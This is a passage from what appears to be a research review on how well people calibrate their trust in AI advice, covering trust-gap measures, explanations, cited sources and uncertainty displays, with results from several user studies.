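Other studies correlate trust with reliability as reliability changes. A high correlation shows that trust moves in the right direction but not that it moves by the right amount, since a person who overreacts to every change can also have a high correlation.

Some researchers instead compare what people do with what they ideally should do. In one experiment, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. The researchers used the aid's reliability and the scoring rules to work out how many images participants should ideally delegate. Delegating more than that might count as over-trust, and delegating fewer as under-trust. But people may also delegate to save effort, even if they doubt the aid.

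The most direct method is to measure trust and performance on the same scale and subtract one from the other. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026, *CRiDiT*) built a chatbot that does this during a conversation, estimating the user's trust and the system's trustworthiness, each from 0 to 1.

*Trust gap* = estimated trust − estimated trustworthiness

The program classes a user as over-trusting if the gap is above a chosen threshold, and as under-trusting if it is below minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, Anna's gap of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 would count as over-trust, and Ben's gap of 0 as calibrated. In estimating trust, the program gives only about 15% of the weight to people's own ratings and the rest to whether they accept its advice.

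Ding and colleagues recorded 144 steps of interaction in fifteen sessions and concluded that subtracting one overall score from another was a poor test of calibration. The system's score started from a general benchmark rather than evidence about the user's task. An observer then adjusted it by judging events in the conversation, so it did not directly measure the quality of the answers, and any error in it would also affect the trust gap.

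Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the AI gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 60%. If Ben expected 30% on easy questions and 90% on hard ones, his average trust would also be 60% and his gap would be 0, even though he had the AI's strengths and weaknesses backwards.

### The gap in a skin-lesion experiment

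Ventura and colleagues had the performance data that Rehman's survey lacked, because they knew the correct diagnosis for every image their 418 participants saw. They calculated the gap as the distance between a participant's ratings and each of the six performance figures. For example, a person with an average trust of 0.70 who saw cases in which the AI was right 60% of the time would have an accuracy gap of 0.10.

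The five introductions to the AI, which the researchers assigned at random, contained:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the AI was confident
- two examples in which it was unconfident
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that small changes to an image, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the prediction

Each of the five sets of 15 cases included a confident correct prediction, a confident wrong one and an unconfident one, as well as cases where the information on the screen conflicted. To encourage careful judgement, the researchers paid a £1.50 bonus to the 10% of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy.

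They then calculated how much of the variation in people's ratings, and in the gap, depended on the cases those people had seen. For the gap, they also calculated how much additional variation the introduction explained. The results for the gap are averages across the performance figures.

| What participants rated | Rating explained by cases | Gap explained by cases | Gap explained by introduction |
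|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the whole system | 0.2% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Trust in individual predictions | 6.4% | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8% | 33.1% | 3.1% |

The cases explained far more of the gap than the introduction did. Ventura and colleagues took this to mean that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But the gap partly consists of the AI's performance on each set of cases, so the set can explain the gap even if no participant notices a difference.

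Suppose everyone's trust is 0.70, and the AI is right on 80% of one set of cases and 50% of another. The gaps between trust and accuracy are then 0.10 and 0.20, so the set explains all the variation in the gap even though trust never changes. If participants had matched their trust perfectly to the AI's accuracy on the cases they saw, the gap would have been zero for every set, and the set would have explained no variation in it. The 6.4% for trust in individual predictions is therefore better evidence of whether people noticed the AI's quality, and it suggests that they noticed it only a little.

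Only the introduction that showed the AI's limitations had a reliable effect. Compared with no examples, it changed the gap for trust in individual predictions on three of the six performance figures and the gap for estimated accuracy on four. It had no clear effect on trust in the whole system once the researchers allowed for differences between participants, such as their general readiness to trust AI. Confident and unconfident examples did not differ in their effects.

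Even the demonstration did not clearly improve calibration. It raised people's trust in individual predictions, which moved their ratings closer to performance figures that had been well above them, but further from figures that were already below them.

The researchers also expected calibration to improve as participants saw more cases, but they found no evidence that it did. Trust fell by about 0.2 points out of 100 with each case, and this decline was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for the introduction. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the system barely changed either. The researchers could not reliably estimate how the gap itself changed over time, so their conclusion about calibration rests on the trust ratings alone. Participants also had little to learn from, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses.

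Ventura and colleagues did not ask participants whether their trust was calibrated, but the results suggest that most would probably have said it was about right, whichever set they had seen. Participants' ratings of trust and estimated accuracy rose and fell almost together, and averaged 0.70 and 0.72. A participant who checked one against the other would have found them nearly equal.

### What people know about their own reliance

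People may be better at judging their own behaviour than an AI's performance. A radiologist knows whether she looked closely at a scan before accepting a program's mark, even if she does not know whether the mark was right.

Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, compared how students rated their own reliance with how they behaved. Fifty students solved 14 programming problems with chatbot suggestions, six of which were deliberately wrong. They then rated how often they had accepted suggestions without understanding them and whether they had checked answers against their own knowledge. These ratings correlated at 0.355 with the share of wrong suggestions each student had accepted. With only 50 students, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.09 to 0.58.

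The students were therefore only slightly aware of their over-reliance. Their satisfaction with the chatbot correlated with over-reliance almost equally well, at 0.348, so asking whether they liked it would have been about as informative as asking whether they had relied on it too much.

Trust correlated more strongly with over-reliance (0.441), and students who trusted the chatbot more also tended to score lower on appropriate reliance (−0.303). In Rehman's survey, people who were more trusting also felt better calibrated. If the same was true of these students, those who felt best calibrated would often have been those who accepted the most wrong suggestions. Pitts and colleagues did not ask about calibration, so this is a guess.

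People can also underestimate how often they will use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted on average that they would use AI for 33% of tasks, but they used it for 47%.

*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) compared students' reports with their behaviour on individual tasks. Students reported how much ChatGPT had influenced each answer. Among those who used ChatGPT freely, these reports correlated at only 0.24 with whether the answer matched ChatGPT's recommendation. The correlation was 0.51 among students who first answered three questions about their reasons for accepting or rejecting the recommendation. A match is an imperfect sign of reliance, because some students had already chosen the same answer before they consulted ChatGPT.

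Some of Ren's figures also contradict each other. ChatGPT was wrong on about 34% of the tasks for the students who used it freely. They reportedly matched its recommendation 59% of the time and accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations. At those rates, they could have answered at most about 51% of the tasks correctly, but Ren reports 72.4%. The correlations need confirmation from another study.

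### What self-assessed calibration can add

Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust in automated vehicles* that assessing the balance between trust and a system's capabilities reveals more about how, why and when people use automation than measuring that balance objectively. They describe a driver who gets ready to take over because she expects the car to ask her to. One can reasonably call her trust well calibrated without quantifying it.

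People act on what they believe about a system, so their beliefs are worth studying. But judging whether those beliefs are right requires facts about the system. For example, Walker and colleagues describe distrusting a car that drives safely and legally as poor calibration, and an observer has to know how the car drives to make that judgment.

Self-assessed calibration is most useful as a measure of how confident people are in their own trust. Anna and a colleague might both overestimate an AI's accuracy by 30 percentage points, but the colleague might admit that he doesn't know how far to trust it, which gives him a reason to check its answers that Anna lacks. Rehman warns that a confident but mistaken sense of calibration could sustain over-reliance. Researchers can identify people who are confident in misplaced trust by measuring both their confidence and the gap between their trust and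 the AI's accuracy.

A low self-rating can be useful even without performance data. If a radiologist says she cannot tell when to trust her program, the hospital has a reason to offer her training or show her the program's past results. A radiologist who rates herself highly may also need this help.

To learn whether a radiologist's trust in a program that marks scans is calibrated, a hospital would need to know how well the program performs on the kinds of scan she reads. It should choose the performance measure in advance, so that it cannot pick the one that makes her look best calibrated. It could then ask her how likely each mark is to be right and compare her answers with the program's measured accuracy.

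A person's decisions need to be measured separately, with case-by-case rates such as RAIR and RSR. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests that researchers also record how people check an AI's answers, for example by counting the sources they open and the follow-up questions they ask. Someone who accepts ten answers without checking any will have a perfect score if all ten are right, but would probably have accepted a wrong answer too.

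Rehman recommends that organisations periodically show users cases in which the AI was wrong. A hospital could also ask the radiologist how many of the program's last 20 marks were right, rather than whether her trust is appropriate, and then show her the biopsy results.

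## Why do explanations often fail to produce appropriate reliance?

In most experiments, explanations have either made people accept more of an AI's advice, whether right or wrong, or made no difference. Researchers had hoped that explanations would let people catch the AI's mistakes, so that a radiologist who saw why her program marked a shadow as a tumour could accept the marks that rest on good reasons and reject the others. Explanations have helped in this way mostly when they gave people a quick way to check the answer itself.

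For an explanation to help the radiologist catch a mistake, several things have to go right:

- The explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it describes what actually led the program to its answer.
- It differs in some visible way between right and wrong answers.
- She can check it against the scan with the knowledge she has.
- She takes the trouble to check it.

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to be faithful. If any of the other conditions isn't met, the user will be no better at spotting errors than without the explanation.

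### Explanations that don't match the AI's reasoning

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to people) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their goal). An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it makes sense but doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Suppose a program that checks scans for cancer has learned to react to a label that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner of each image, because that hospital treats many cancer patients. If the program's explanation mentions the irregular edge of a shadow, the radiologist will look at the edge, find it irregular and not learn about the label.

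In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem has no general solution for large neural networks. Developers usually explain such a network's answers afterwards, using a simpler second model or estimates of how much each part of the input mattered. A full account of the network's calculations would overwhelm most users, but one simple enough to follow omits or misstates much of what happened.

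In one study, people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. In another, 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased AI, shown with explanations, lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, consider faithfulness less important for a single decision. An explanation can give good grounds for an answer even if the AI reached it some other way. If the program displayed last year's scan, the radiologist could see that the shadow had grown, whether or not the program had used that scan. Faithful explanations matter more to someone who wants to learn over time what an AI can do, or to a developer looking for faults such as the reaction to the scanner label.

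### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

Many early experiments used AIs that were much more accurate than the participants. Fok and Weld point out that this left it unclear whether explanations had improved people's judgement or just persuaded them to agree with the AI.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) by choosing AIs about as accurate as the participants. People judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the law-exam preparation book (the experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. About 100 people took part in each version of each task.

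Everyone who had AI help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this highlighted the words behind the AI's choice, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the highlighted words were added.

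The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People seem to have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was generally competent. On the book reviews, however, the highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong.

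Bansal and colleagues also tested a more balanced version of the explanations, which added the case for the AI's second choice when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy did not rise. A person who doubts a wrong answer still has to find the right one. Highlights chosen by a person did no better than highlights chosen by software.

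Language models can easily produce convincing explanations for wrong answers. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers took 12 factual questions that most people get wrong and asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer to each was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. ChatGPT wrote a fluent paragraph each time. The researchers then showed 308 people answers to eight of the questions and attributed them to a model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. When an answer was right and came without sources, adding the explanation raised agreement from 67.2% to 78.2%. Explanations also made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

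Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, whereas none of the 12 for right answers did. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But the other nine explanations for wrong answers were consistent, so checking them for contradictions would not have revealed a problem.

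### More agreement without better judgement

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, published in November 2026, explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance but did not help people reject wrong advice. The 240 participants, who all had experience of buying or assessing used cars, judged whether 16 cars were reasonably priced. A language model gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw written explanations, and some saw separate verdicts based on the photos and on the technical specifications.

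| What participants saw | Right decisions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| Overall advice and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72.1% | 36.4% |
| Overall advice and explanation | 63.9% | 71.9% | 40.0% |
| Overall advice, separate verdicts and explanations | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

The rates in the first and last rows of the table imply that people who saw the most information were barely better at telling right advice from wrong than people who saw the least (*d′* of 0.38 versus 0.31). Those who saw the most made more right decisions mainly because they accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right. All four groups would have done better by accepting all the advice, which would have made 75% of their decisions right.

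The separate verdicts contributed to the higher acceptance mainly when they agreed. Displaying matching photo and specification verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%, while displaying conflicting verdicts changed almost nothing. But agreement did not make the AI's advice more likely to be right, because the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants seem to have treated two matching verdicts as independent confirmation, although both came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

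These explanations described how the system reached its advice but added no new evidence about the car. They may even have drawn attention away from the car. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people how a model worked could make them less likely to notice its large errors.

### Whether the user can check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI states that a maze has a route to the exit and draws it. Finding a route could take a person several minutes, but they can follow the line in seconds to see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists study many problems like this, which are slow to solve but quick to check.

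The type of explanation matters less than whether it helps a person check the AI's answer. If someone asks where Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the person can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the person still can't tell whether the AI is right, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The AI can also reach a correct answer for a bad reason, and a user who notices the bad reason may reject the answer.

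Even a checkable explanation may support only one kind of conclusion. If an AI draws a route through a maze and it crosses a wall, the user knows that this route fails, but another route to the same exit might work. If the user must find the closest of three exits, a route to the AI's choice doesn't help much, because the user also needs the shortest routes to the other two.

To support their argument, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies. Each result showed whether people given AI explanations had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

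| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Results | People with AI beat both |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

In the three successes without verification, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence also outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The pattern fits the theory perfectly, but it rests on only five results, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the outcomes were public. A stricter test would have other people classify the explanations before seeing how participants performed.

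The theory also accounts for tasks where no explanation is likely to help much. Whether a defendant will be arrested again, for example, depends partly on events that have not happened yet. An AI can list the defendant's age and record as its reasons, but nobody can use them to confirm the prediction.

### The effort of checking

People may not check an AI's answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain from it. They can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer or accept it. Accepting it takes almost no effort, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

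A simplified version of this idea fits in one line. If a check always leads to the right answer, it is worth making when

(1 − the AI's accuracy) × the value of a right answer > the effort of checking

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents. If checking the explanation exposes every error, it adds 10 cents on average, so it is worthwhile for a person who would do that work for less than 10 cents. If a right answer earns 1 cent, checking adds only 0.2 cents. Checking also adds less as the AI improves. At 98% accuracy, checking a 50-cent answer adds 1 cent, or half a cent if the explanation exposes only half of the AI's errors.

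Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on 731 people across five studies. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The researchers varied one cost or benefit at a time:

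- **Difficulty of the task.** Highlighted routes made no clear difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, they reduced it.
- **Difficulty of the explanation.** Directions in words ("left, up, right") were harder to follow than a highlighted route, and people who received them over-relied as much as people who received no explanation.
- **Visibility of the error.** In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.
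- **Reward.** People over-relied less when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

In the last study, people also valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to use.

These results are the best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance without any other intervention, such as making people answer first. But they depended on three conditions: every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, anyone could recognise the flaw without special knowledge, and practice mazes with feedback had shown participants that the AI made mistakes. Few explanations outside a laboratory reveal errors so plainly.

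Financial rewards don't make up for an explanation that reveals nothing. Bansal and colleagues paid participants for each correct answer and, on the review task, added a bonus for beating the AI by a good margin, yet explanations did not improve accuracy. In the used-car experiment, participants earned a flat £2.50 and never learned whether their decisions were right, so they had little incentive to look closely. Even if they had looked closely, the explanations would have given them little to check.

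### Sources and evidence

A source gives people something outside the AI's own argument to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports an experiment with 308 people and a smaller, earlier study in which participants thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. In the smaller study, participants gave the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT's was wrong, and they had checked sources in 7 of those. But in 4 of the 30 cases where they checked sources, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

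In the larger experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with three links to real, relevant websites. *Show me the evidence* reports that people clicked at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. Those who clicked may still account for much of the improvement, since the websites were generally accurate and could expose the error. People who didn't open the links should have been more likely to accept a wrong answer, because a respectable link makes the answer look credible.

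Sources in everyday use may be less reliable and harder to check. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine chatbots and found that many designs present references as static decoration rather than as tools for verification. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they did little to support the answer.

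*Show me the evidence* (January 2026) made evidence much easier to reach. Each of 208 participants assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. A language model judged each claim true or false, and was right about half of them. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, then either use the model's verdict or say that the claim needed more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage.

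| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the model's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. People said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Those who saw a written explanation were much less likely to open both documents for every claim, which suggests that they partly read explanations in place of the evidence. This did not measurably harm their decisions in this study, perhaps because they still opened the evidence when an explanation looked weak.

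The experiment cannot show how much the evidence improved decisions, because all three groups had access to it. But it suggests people will read evidence if it is close at hand and they have time. Participants had up to five minutes per claim, and the researchers told them that the documents were reasonably reliable. In ordinary use, people would have to judge reliability for themselves. Participants who wanted to know where a document came from looked for clues in its style, and some took statistics as a sign of a good source.

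Experts can still accept a model's errors when it cites sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Overall, RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, but both depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one source supported the model's answer.

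| | A source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right first answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues see this as a safety risk, and it shows that a citation can make an error more persuasive. However, the physicians had good reason to take apparent support seriously. In the table's first column, the model was right in 121 (84%) of the 144 disagreements where either the physician or the model was right.

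The second column covers 75 such disagreements, and the model was right in 50 of them (67%). Physicians usually kept their own answers in these cases, so they rejected nearly all the wrong advice but also most of the right advice. The study's counts imply that the model alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), which is better than the physicians did with its help.

Every physician in the study saw citations, so it cannot separate the effect of the citations from that of the model's answer. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may also have read its sources more generously, although the instructions asked them to judge the support separately.

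### Where explanations have helped clinicians

Clinical research is more favourable to explanations than most of these experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, 53 of which prominently featured explanations or displays of uncertainty. Thirty-eight of the 53 reported that aids such as heat maps, similar past cases or confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnosis. Twenty-two found that the format mattered and that some formats added mental effort or caused over-reliance. Some studies reported both benefits and problems.

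This count doesn't show that explanations alone caused the improvement. The review's standard comparison was between clinicians with and without AI, which doesn't separate the benefit of a heat map from the benefit of the AI's advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a meta-analysis across fields that did separate them. It found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI's prediction didn't improve it further.

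Some clinical studies provide direct evidence. One that Strong and colleagues describe gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations, and found that explanations made them better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. Such tests are rare, and only 6 of the 57 studies in the review that measured trust used a measure of calibration. Many of the reported successes therefore do not show whether clinicians caught more of the AI's errors.

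The favourable clinical cases have several features that the hotel-review and used-car experiments lacked. Strong and colleagues found the clearest benefits when the AI helped with a specific, limited step, such as highlighting a region of an image, and the clinician made the final decision. A doctor who overlooked a hip fracture may recognise it once the program points to it. As with the maze, the answer is much quicker to confirm than to find, at least for someone who knows what a fracture looks like. People shown highlighted words in a hotel review have no comparable knowledge of what a fake review contains.

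Training may also have helped. In the review, studies that taught clinicians how to read a tool's explanations and uncertainty displays reported better diagnosis and more appropriate reliance, particularly among novices. But less experienced clinicians may accept wrong advice more readily, because they are less able to tell whether the highlighted region shows what the tool reports.

Even an expert can use a highlight to confirm some things more easily than others. It can direct the radiologist to a fracture she missed, but a scan without highlights doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. When the program highlights a faint shadow, she can see the shadow, but she may need a biopsy to find out whether it is a tumour.

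### Testing the AI instead of explaining it

Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts in each domain test AI systems against real outcomes and certify them, and that the field stop trying to win users' trust with explanations produced after the fact. They compare this approach to the use of acetaminophen, a painkiller doctors have prescribed for decades because trials showed that it works, although scientists still don't fully understand how. Developers would continue to study how AI models work internally, but for technical purposes such as finding faults.

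Certification would address part of the problem. A radiologist who knows from independent tests that her program finds 80% of tumours can better judge how much to trust it overall than one who has read many fluent explanations. If the tests covered different kinds of scan, she would also know where to be more careful.

The comparison with medicine is limited, because a patient taking a certified painkiller doesn't have to decide whether each tablet is faulty, whereas the radiologist has to decide whether each of the program's marks is wrong. To decide well, she needs evidence about the particular scan, such as an earlier image or a second test, or a warning from the program when it is less likely than usual to be right.

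## Does showing an AI's uncertainty help people know when to doubt it?

An AI can display its confidence in an answer to warn users when the answer is doubtful. People tend to trust an answer less when the AI sounds or looks unsure, but this has seldom made their decisions more accurate.

A warning can fail at four points. The AI may be just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. The display may lose information about how confident the AI is. The user may overlook the warning or misread it. Finally, a user who rightly doubts an answer may not have a better one.

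Displaying an AI's confidence is a form of transparency. It gives the radiologist an estimate of how likely the program's mark is to be right, but unlike an explanation, it gives no reasons for the mark.

### Is the AI less confident when it is wrong?

An AI's stated confidence can be far too high and still help a person choose which answers to doubt. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model had to choose problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and estimate that chance for each. The researchers later dropped 13 problems that had already been solved or had no clear answer as stated.

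On the remaining 87 problems, the model's estimated chance of success averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved 9. Its estimates were still informative, because it solved 24% of the problems it had rated at 75% or more (4 of 17) and 7% of the others (5 of 70).

Two measures show this difference. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table compares the model's ratings with those of a hypothetical model that solved the same problems but rated every problem at 10%.

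| | Actual ratings | 10% for every problem |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 61.7% | 10% |
| Problems solved | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Brier score | 0.351 | 0.093 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The hypothetical model is almost perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone choose a problem. The real model's ratings rank problems better than chance despite being badly calibrated, although nine successes are too few to say precisely how much better. A good ranking is enough for someone who only wants to know which answers to check first. Someone choosing between the AI's judgement and their own also needs accurate numbers, because a rating of 80% might persuade them to drop an answer they were 70% sure of.

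Some models' confidence ratings vary too little to help people choose which answers to check. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90% or more for nearly all its answers. In one part of the test, 118 answers had an average confidence of 98%, and 22 of them were wrong. Another five had lower ratings, and four of those were wrong, so someone who checked only those five would have missed the other 22 errors. The ratings of Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more and were closer to its accuracy.

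Question difficulty matters as well as the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% confidence on every question, so its confidence must have separated some right answers from wrong ones. Five of the 15 models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% each time.

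The same two leading models looked much worse on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% correctly with a calibration error of 46%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% correctly with an error of 50%. Scale AI, which publishes the leaderboard, calculates these errors from the confidence the models state. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the apparent overconfidence, since an outside investigation suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

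Michael and colleagues suggest that hard questions produce overconfidence because difficulty lowers a model's accuracy more than its confidence. In their life-expectancy test, each 10-point drop in the best achievable score added about 7 points of overconfidence for ordinary chat models and less than 2 for reasoning models. A model can even be more uncertain when it is more accurate. In a puzzle described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-5 placed 58% of pieces correctly from an image of the board and 72% from a written description, yet was slightly more uncertain with the description.

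OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models by December 2026, so the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 may already be out of date. The figures also depend on difficulty, which is a reason to measure any model's confidence on the task at hand instead of relying on a general benchmark.

### Putting confidence into words

A model's confidence may contain useful information that its users never receive. Steyvers and colleagues calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The table shows the discrimination gap, which is the difference between how well that confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones (measured by AUC) and how well people's estimates did when they had read only the model's explanation.

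| Model | Model's internal confidence | People who read its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

In a second set of experiments, 179 people read explanations that began by saying the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. People were more confident in the answer when the explanation expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

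The wording in these experiments did not depend on the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects confidence, the researchers kept only the responses in which the two happened to match. Among these, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, because no participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence. People who used such a system might learn over time to take the wording more seriously.

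Small differences in phrasing can also affect how much people rely on an AI. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites research in which "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on a model's wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but".

### One figure for the answer or several for its parts

*U-Lens* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty expressed in words from numerical forms, such as percentages, and graphical forms, such as shading. Besides choosing a form, designers have to decide how much of an answer each signal should cover. If a language model writes a paragraph with nine true statements and one false one, a single percentage for the whole paragraph doesn't show which statement is false.

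Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw the answer's words shaded in red, with darker shades for words the model had been less sure of.

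| Uncertainty display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One percentage | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Diagram of arguments | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, with no clear sign that this depended on whether the AI was right. One possible reason is that the shading reflected how predictable each word was, not whether the statement was true. A false claim in familiar phrasing might have little shading, which a reader could take as a sign of reliability.

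People who saw the diagram checked the AI's answers less often. They opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with no display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Elsewhere, the paper reports much lower link rates for the diagram group, so the size of the drop in link use is uncertain. The researchers suggest that the diagram may have let people judge answers without outside sources, but their judgments were no more accurate.

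Some evidence suggests that showing uncertainty helped people direct their checks to wrong answers. Participants who saw a single percentage reported searching the web for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. But the group that saw no uncertainty display also tended to check wrong answers more often, so people may have been reacting partly to the answers themselves.

The experiment doesn't show that finer detail is useless in general. The researchers deliberately kept answers on which the model was confidently wrong, because current models produce them, and no display of the model's uncertainty can reveal such errors. The three displays also differed in how the researchers calculated and drew the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain their different results.

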